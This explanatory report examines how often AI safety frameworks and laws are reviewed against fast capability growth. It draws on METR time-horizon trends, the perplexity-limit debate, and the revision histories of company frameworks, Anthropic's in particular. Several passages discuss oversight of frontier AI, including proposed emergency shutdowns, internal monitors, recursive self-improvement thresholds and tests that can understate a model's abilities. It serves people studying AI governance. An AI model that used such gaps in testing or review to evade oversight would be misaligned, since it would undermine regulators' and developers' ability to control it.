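# How often AI safety commitments should be reviewed, given how fast AI capabilities change

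## What is a review cycle, and why does its length matter?

A review cycle is the process that begins when someone notices that a rule may be out of date and ends when a changed rule takes effect. Its length has become a subject in its own right in artificial intelligence because models change within months and many of the rules about them are only a few years old. Some of these rules are laws, and others are policies that AI companies write for themselves. The companies' policies came first, and lawmakers have borrowed from them.

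### Safety frameworks and how they spread

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and how it will respond to the results. Most frameworks pair a capability threshold, meaning a described level of ability, with the stronger safeguards the company thinks that ability calls for. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, describes this as an "if-then" structure in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The company can wait to add the safeguards until a model has the ability, but it decides in advance what it will do then.

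Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a typical pairing of a threshold with safeguards. An AI system reaches the threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model. After a model crosses a threshold, the developer still has to judge whether the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or keep training it.

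The statements in a framework or a law are its commitments, and they range in strength from "must" to "may". Under California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), a large developer "shall" write a framework and comply with it. Elon Musk's company xAI lists procedures that it "may utilize". Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap falls between these two. It is a list of goals that the company publicly grades itself against but describes as "not hard commitments". Strength matters for review because a company can keep a vague promise up to date with little effort, and outsiders learn little from it.

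According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first company policy that September, and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework a few months later. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, from Amazon to China's Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. Under the agreement, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies could change their approach, provided they explained the change publicly. They also promised to keep their internal governance under continuous review, but set no date for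 doing so.

METR counted twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. All twelve had a passage on updating the policy, though a few of these passages contained little more than an expectation that updates would happen. Nine frameworks covered when to test models.

Lawmakers then took up the same design. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, agree to define tiers of risk by what a model can do. California's Senate Bill 53 made the framework a legal duty for large developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar schemes. In November 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described new Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside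 AI companies, and an updated federal bill with a new category of catastrophic risk from AI that trains its own successors.

The California model has one review cycle inside another. The state can change what a framework must cover, but the company decides what the framework contains, so the law can be up to date while the framework is outdated.

### Three clocks

How often a company "reviews" its safety can mean at least three things. The review interval is the longest time a framework or law may go before someone must consider whether to change it. The evaluation interval is the longest a developer may go before testing its models again for dangerous capabilities. The reporting interval is the time between published accounts of a developer's risks and safeguards.

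People confuse reviewing a safety policy with checking models or reporting risks partly because the intervals can be the same. Microsoft, for instance, sets a six-month interval for both discussing its framework and routinely checking its models. Anthropic, by contrast, promises a risk report every three to six months but sets no interval for policy changes, which its officers propose "as needed".

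The testing, reporting and review cycles catch different failures. A developer tests a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, and reports the result so that outsiders can see and challenge it. Only a review requires anyone to ask whether the threshold is in the right place.

A hypothetical developer adopts a framework in January that sets a threshold for hacking ability. Its staff measure this ability by giving one copy of a model one program to break into. The developer promises to test every three months, report every six and review the framework every twelve. In March, it starts selling teams of several hundred agents, all copies of the model, that divide a task among themselves. Nobody had such teams in mind when they wrote the threshold, and the framework is not due for review until the following January.

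| Clock | Promise | What the developer did | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Every 3 months | Tested in April, July, October, January and April | None |
| Reporting | Every 6 months | Reported in July and January | None |
| Review | Every 12 months | Reviewed the framework in June of the second year; the review was due in January | 5 months |

For fifteen months, from March of the first year to June of the second, the tests measured a single copy while customers used hundreds, though anyone following the reports would have seen tests done on time and might well have felt reassured. Only five of those months passed because the review was late. The other ten came from the interval between reviews, and would have passed even if the review had been held on the day it was due. The reverse can also happen, when a company rewrites its framework every few weeks but still falls behind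 on its tests.

### What sets a review going

Legislators who expect a law to become outdated can include a review clause, which requires an evaluation of the law by a set date. Or they can include a sunset clause, which ends the law, or a power it grants, on a set date unless they renew it. If legislators do nothing, an outdated law stays in force under a review clause, whereas a sunset clause ends even a law that was working well.

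A review trigger is an event or measurement, such as a jump in capability or an incident, that starts a review regardless of the date. Google DeepMind combines a schedule with a trigger. It updates its framework yearly, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has "materially undermined" the framework's adequacy. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a more mechanical trigger. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company must define a more advanced threshold.

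Events can also force an unscheduled review. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's Astra model had also come close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattack ability, so both an incident and a measurement gave OpenAI reason to review the framework.

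A trigger has no effect until someone notices it, though. G42 can't learn that a model has reached a threshold until it runs a test, so this type of trigger works only as fast as the testing behind it. Some triggers also bring forward a test of the models rather than a review of the rules. The Korean company Naver, for example, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance has risen sixfold.

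### The pacing problem

Lawyers worried about slow rules and fast technology well before the current AI boom. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collected thirteen chapters on what its subtitle calls *The Pacing Problem*, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. Gary Marchant, the legal scholar among the editors, wrote that "successive waves of technical change" were washing over societies at an exponential pace, citing robotics and biotechnology among his examples.

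Tekla Emborg applied the argument to AI in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Emborg's evidence includes the speed of adoption, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and Facebook took four and a half years. Those figures measure how fast a product spreads, not how fast its abilities grow, but either can make a rule outdated. By December 2026, Microsoft was making the same complaint about its own industry. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) opens by stating that AI is moving faster than "our collective ability to keep the public safe".

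Emborg sees two ways to narrow the gap, which can be combined. One is to speed up the rules. In the EU this can mean a delegated act, a rule by which the European Commission changes specified parts of a law without passing a new one. This reduces democratic control somewhat because elected bodies no longer have to approve each change, although the European Parliament and the Council of member governments can still block a delegated act or take the power back. Businesses may also find it harder to plan around a law whose scope can change. Emborg considers both drawbacks tolerable.

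The other way is to slow the technology. In 2023 this mostly meant an open letter calling for a moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause like this keeps existing rules useful for longer. It does less for rules about what happens inside a company, because a developer can hold back a release while it continues to train the model and use it internally.

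### Too long and too short

If the technology changes the day after a review, nobody has to look at the rule again until the review interval, *T*, has passed, and the review cycle then takes a further time, *c*. The old rule can therefore stay in force for *T + c* after the change. A measure of capability with a doubling time of *d* grows by a factor of 2^((T + c)/d) in that period.

If a capability measure doubles every six months (an invented figure), reviews are yearly, and changes take six months to agree and adopt, the measure grows by a factor of 2³, or eight, over those 18 months. With a review every four years, the factor is 2⁹, or 512. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. An eightfold rise in a measure doesn't make a rule eight times worse. A duty to protect whistleblowers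 hardly depends on capability, while a threshold that names a particular test may fail after one new model.

The second term, *c*, is easy to forget and can be large. The European Commission wrote its 2021 proposal for the AI Act around systems with a specific purpose and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then came out, and Emborg recounts that negotiators were still fighting over how to treat such models in the last weeks of talks, in December 2023. Part of the proposal was out of date before it became law. Amending the Act itself might take less time than first enacting it, but an amendment has to go through the same institutions.

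Short review intervals can cause problems too, and the best-documented example comes from testing. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid what Anthropic (2026) calls "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do). The company said the short interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods.

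This explanation comes from a company that loosened its own rule, so it calls for some caution. It also concerns the interval between evaluations, not reviews. Still, the mechanism seems likely to apply to reviews too, because a serious review of a threshold needs evidence about threats and safeguards that takes time to gather, often from the same few specialists.

Lawmakers also face what Ziosi describes as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late can leave society exposed. A workable review cycle makes acting early less risky, because a mistake does less harm when lawmakers can correct it soon. But they need new evidence to correct it, and if they review the policy before any has come in, they can only repeat their original guess.

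Frequent review also affects how much people can rely on a promise. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and kept the most ambitious safeguards only as recommendations for the whole industry. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new text was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The person who led the rewrite conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", like Ulysses, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

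The rewrite came 29 months after the first version, so short review intervals did not cause the problem in this case. They would add to it, however, because every review is also a chance to weaken the commitment. A rival deciding whether to match an expensive safeguard, or a government deciding whether it can do without a law, needs some confidence that the commitment will still hold next year.

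## How fast are AI capabilities changing?

The formula for growth between reviews needs a doubling time, and the best-known estimate comes from METR's work on time horizons. METR first put it at about seven months, based on models released between 2019 and early 2025. Its later estimates, based only on models released since 2023, are closer to four months. Both figures describe software tasks that a computer can score, and they don't apply well to some other kinds of work. Anyone setting a review interval therefore has several doubling times to choose from.

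### From timed tasks to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer ones is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours. Professionals with an average of five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity made timed attempts at most of the tasks. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, where an ordinary average would be two and a half.

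AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is a model plus the software that lets it run commands and use tools. Each attempt was automatically scored as a success or a failure.

For each agent, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts the length of a task into a probability of success:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

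Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *β* sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Fitting the equation means finding the *h* and *β* that best match the agent's record of successes and failures.

Suppose an agent has an *h* of one hour and a *β* of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. The curve gives it a 77% chance on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour task. For an 80% chance, the task can't be longer than about 12 minutes. These numbers are invented, but the drop from one hour to 12 minutes is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

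The researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. They then resampled the tasks and attempts 10,000 times, refitting the line each time, to see how much this estimate depended on which tasks were in the set.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results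 on the rest.

### From seven months to about four

GPT-2, released in 2019, could complete tasks that take people two seconds about half the time. For OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, the equivalent task length was 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that this length doubled every 207 days over that period (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). At an 80% success rate, it doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. But o3 was well above the long-run trend, and Kwa and colleagues had already suggested, when they first published their paper in March 2025, that the trend may have sped up in 2024.

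In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and changed its testing software. For models released since 2023, this shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. Much of the apparent speed-up in the headline figure, from 207 days to 131, therefore came from looking at a more recent period, and it came partly from the new tasks and software. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts METR's results file with later corrections and additions, and gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and about 188 days for the whole record.

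METR published another update on 20 November 2026, with many longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

Forecasters have struggled to keep up with these revisions. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already looked much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

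### Why the slope is firmer than any single horizon

The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to show whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it. The interval is this wide because there are too few long tasks. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit.

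By May 2026, METR was warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's chart as ending that month with Claude Mythos. The next major update to the chart, the most widely used gauge of AI progress, came six months later. With time horizons doubling about every four months, that gap was longer than one doubling time.

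The human completion times are also uncertain. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks in the original set because they had no usable human attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the enlarged set rely on experts' estimates instead of measured times. In a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors adds that most of the longer tasks lack measured times. If the experts consistently overestimate or underestimate the times for long tasks, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

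*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of this problem, suggests that the trend is fairly reliable but the horizons of individual models are not. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, depending on how fast the people timed were, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles too, but the slope of the trend stays the same. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger engineers, but this remains untested.

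The choice of tasks can also distort a result in ways that a confidence interval doesn't show. *How to game the METR plot* criticises people for drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples. In its example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve.

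Nguyen and Fithian found a subtler problem with METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In the data, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025. Some of the fast growth since 2023 may have come from how little difficulty rises in that range. The two statisticians don't dispute that growth has been exponential, but they think people should read the horizons alongside a plot of how human time relates to difficulty.

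*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several growth curves that match past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Even if growth is exponential, the forecast dates depend heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, it would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in mid-2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or in early 2028 with the original doubling time of 207 days.

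### Other measures and other domains

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks on one scale, using a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test. But the points on the scale have no natural meaning. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) sets Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on a companion index for mathematics, to match the ECI's scale. GPT-5 is clearly better, but the scores don't show how many times better, so the index gives a rate in points per year and no doubling time.

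Researchers also measure how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match last year's model with about a sixth of the computation. Efficiency is one contributor to progress rather than a measure of ability, but it matters to any rule that identifies powerful models by the computation used to train them.

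| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, first task set | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Time horizon, first task set | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time horizon, enlarged set | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time horizon, November 2026 update | Recent models | About 110 days | 10 times |
| Time horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Late 2023 to 2024 | About 70 days | 37 times |
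| Time horizon on WeirdML | June 2023 to February 2026 | About 146 days | 5.7 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Estimate of December 2025 | About 141 days | 6 times |

Two of these rows apply METR's idea to other people's tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real faults from public software projects. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on it, half the 143 days they found on their own tasks for models released in 2024. They suspect that the benchmark's time labels are too low for its easier tasks, which would exaggerate the growth. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's, but its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate for the same model.

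Time horizons vary much more outside coding. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its ordinary screen. Horizons for this visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models processed images poorly. The note on limitations puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR found exponential trends in the other domains too, though the data behind many of them are weaker.

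Some abilities have improved too abruptly for a doubling time to be much use. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to solve unfamiliar game-like environments. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% using the standard setup for connecting models to the test, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the same setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The adapted setup raised Astra's score by nearly 30 points, so a developer who tests with a poor setup can badly underestimate its own model.

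Models have done less well on tasks that call for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, included some of these tasks. Models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own office work and none reached the standard it expects of an employee. Astra averaged 17 points less than Fable, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index.

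These results show how capable AI systems were when tested, but not yet how fast they are improving. The same is true of some abilities that worry governments, such as persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A single comparison with people can't show how fast this ability is growing, or whether a yearly check would be often enough.

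*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges METR's trend with data on how often models succeed at real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolated for the same models on METR's scale were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Part of the gap may come from who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own code than its maintainers did, so a company that times tasks by its own staff will get much shorter horizons for the same model. That can't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. But that record covers only four months, and Naam estimated the horizons on METR's scale from index scores because METR had not measured the models.

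### Is progress speeding up?

There is good evidence for one speed-up, in 2024. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index), the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

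On the fourth measure, built from WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI warns that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in the rate of progress. But it also notes that the three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

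Evidence for a second speed-up, since late 2025, comes mainly from one company. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's broader estimate, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports it, is that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.)

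Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The result also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz finds the conclusion unsurprising but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. A regulator relying on released models would therefore notice a speed-up later than the company did.

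In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up from AI, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

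The two statements are partly compatible because one concerns the rate of progress and the other its causes. If each improvement takes more research than the last, AI could be doing a growing share of that research while the rate stays level. Kavukcuoglu may also have had more recent work in mind. Still, the October statement is based on a measured index and the November one on an executive's judgment in an interview, so the October statement is better evidence of whether Google has sped up. Together with METR's assessment, it suggests that progress had sped up at one leading developer but not clearly at another.

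### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

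Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ))

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random from four options. A better model might give the right piece a probability of one half, which would make its perplexity 2.

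This yardstick is attractive because nobody has to time engineers or invent week-long tasks, and the scores don't reach a ceiling as soon as models can pass an exam. Companies would have to agree on a hidden set of passages and on how to count the pieces of text, since different models split text differently, but both problems are solvable.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models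 became more capable.

Epoch AI's results partly support this objection. The 2024 speed-up coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so perplexity could have missed much of the largest well-documented change of pace. Training computation would be hard to use instead. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Time horizons can also mislead. According to METR's note on limitations, developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade, so models may improve faster on METR's kind of test than at the work it is meant to represent.

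## How often do AI companies revise their safety frameworks?

AI companies' promises about review are a poor guide to how often they revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic has never set a deadline for revising its policy, yet it published four new versions between April and July 2026. Naver aimed to test its models every quarter but left its framework unchanged for two years. Five of the twelve companies with frameworks had published only one version by about September 2026.

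### Promised intervals and actual dates

Most of the dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects every public version of the twelve frameworks. Some of the stated intervals are for reviewing the framework, and others are for testing models or publishing reports. The entries for OpenAI, Meta and xAI concern testing only.

| Company | Stated interval | Versions published | Gap between versions |
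|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No interval for revising the policy. Testing every 3 months (2023), then every 6 (2024). Risk reports every 3 to 6 months (2026) | 19 Sep 2023; 15 Oct 2024; 31 Mar and 14 May 2025; 24 Feb, 2 Apr, 29 Apr, 26 May and 8 Jul 2026 | 27 days to 13 months |
| OpenAI | No testing interval in its 2025 version | 18 Dec 2023; 15 Apr 2025 | 16 months |
| Google DeepMind | Review at least once a year | 17 May 2024; 4 Feb and 22 Sep 2025; 17 Apr 2026 | 7 to 9 months |
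| Meta | No testing interval in its 2025 version | 3 Feb 2025; 7 Apr 2026 | 14 months |
| Microsoft | Discussion of the framework every 6 months (2025), then every 12 (2026) | 8 Feb 2025; Feb 2026 | 12 months |
| xAI | No testing interval in its August 2025 version | 10 Feb, 20 Feb, 20 Aug and 30 Dec 2025; 30 Jun 2026 | 10 days to 6 months |
| Naver | Testing every 3 months (2024); no fixed interval (2026) | 17 Jun 2024; 7 Jul 2026 | 25 months |

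Google has stayed well within its yearly limit, and the gaps between versions have shrunk from 263 days to 230 and then 207. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company only to review the framework each year, not to update it. Reviewers must ask whether the framework still suits the risks and whether Google has followed it. Afterwards, Google "may" change its thresholds or methods. A new version therefore shows that a review took place, but Google could also review the framework without publishing a new version.

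The same caution applies to the five companies with only one version of their framework: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA. Magic's dates from July 2024 and the others from February 2025. These companies may have reviewed their frameworks and found nothing to change, though that would be surprising given how much models changed over those 19 months or more.

An outside deadline seems to have mattered more than any company's own timetable. The Seoul signatories had promised to have a framework by the February 2025 summit in France, and seven of the twelve companies published their first between 3 and 17 February. Google published its second version in the same two weeks. The Seoul agreement set no date for a second version, and four of those seven companies have not published one.

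Version dates also don't capture every change. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in March 2025, 53 days after publishing version 1.1 of its framework, Meta replaced it with a file that no longer covered models that only match the best existing ones.

Companies also make changes in separate documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published an additional Frontier Governance Framework, which counting only versions of its main framework would miss. The main framework was 17 months old in September 2026, and a rewrite was under way.

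### Anthropic's move from tests to reports

In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic reported four lapses, including the three-day overrun that ended the quarterly rounds of tests. The company said the extra days had made the tests better.

Two of the other lapses concerned the quality of the tests. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for, a sixfold increase in scale. Both lapses are consistent with Anthropic's explanation that quarterly deadlines left too little time for good testing, but don't prove it.

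The remaining lapse shows how a detailed policy can need repeated revision. Anthropic had named placeholder tasks in its policy for measuring how well a model works on its own. Staff then switched to tasks they considered better, and the company later acknowledged that, on one reading, they should have updated the policy too. In version 2.0, Anthropic stopped naming tests in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests change so often that getting board approval beforehand was impractical.

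Version 2.0 also introduced the six-month timetable. Anthropic had to make a full assessment when either a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or six months' worth of improvements made after its main training had accumulated. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The company counted the later improvements in calendar months because it had no better way to measure how much they add. In its current policy, Anthropic gives ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an example of a normal pace. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would usually have come first.

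The February 2026 rewrite replaced both conditions with a requirement to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report includes test results for the models it covers and must also describe the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The maximum interval is still six months, but it is now measured between publications.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It can leave smaller advances for a later report. Since July 2026, a report has only had to cover models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a smaller advance released the day after that date might not appear in one for about seven months.

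Anthropic was already finding it harder to get clear answers from tests. Two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. If a test can't settle the question, repeating it every few months achieves little. A written argument that weighs several kinds of evidence may be more useful, though it takes longer to prepare.

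The new policy needed changes almost at once:

| Version | Days since the last version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | 37 | Clearer wording for the AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause development |
| 3.2 (29 April) | 27 | New powers over outside review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board that oversees the company |
| 3.3 (26 May) | 27 | A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; changes to the rules on analyses between reports |
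| 3.4 (8 July) | 43 | A second revision of the AI research threshold; changes to what risk reports cover and who may see them in full |

Zhu's collection, which runs to about September 2026, contains no later version.

Anthropic needed three attempts to define the AI research threshold. In February it referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and in April Anthropic specified the second. It was still unclear whether AI would meet the threshold if progress held steady only because AI tools made up for a slowdown elsewhere. In July the company decided that it would not, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

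These distinctions had practical importance by the autumn. METR's October estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up is close to the doubling in Anthropic's definition, so the choice of baseline could determine whether the company has crossed its own threshold.

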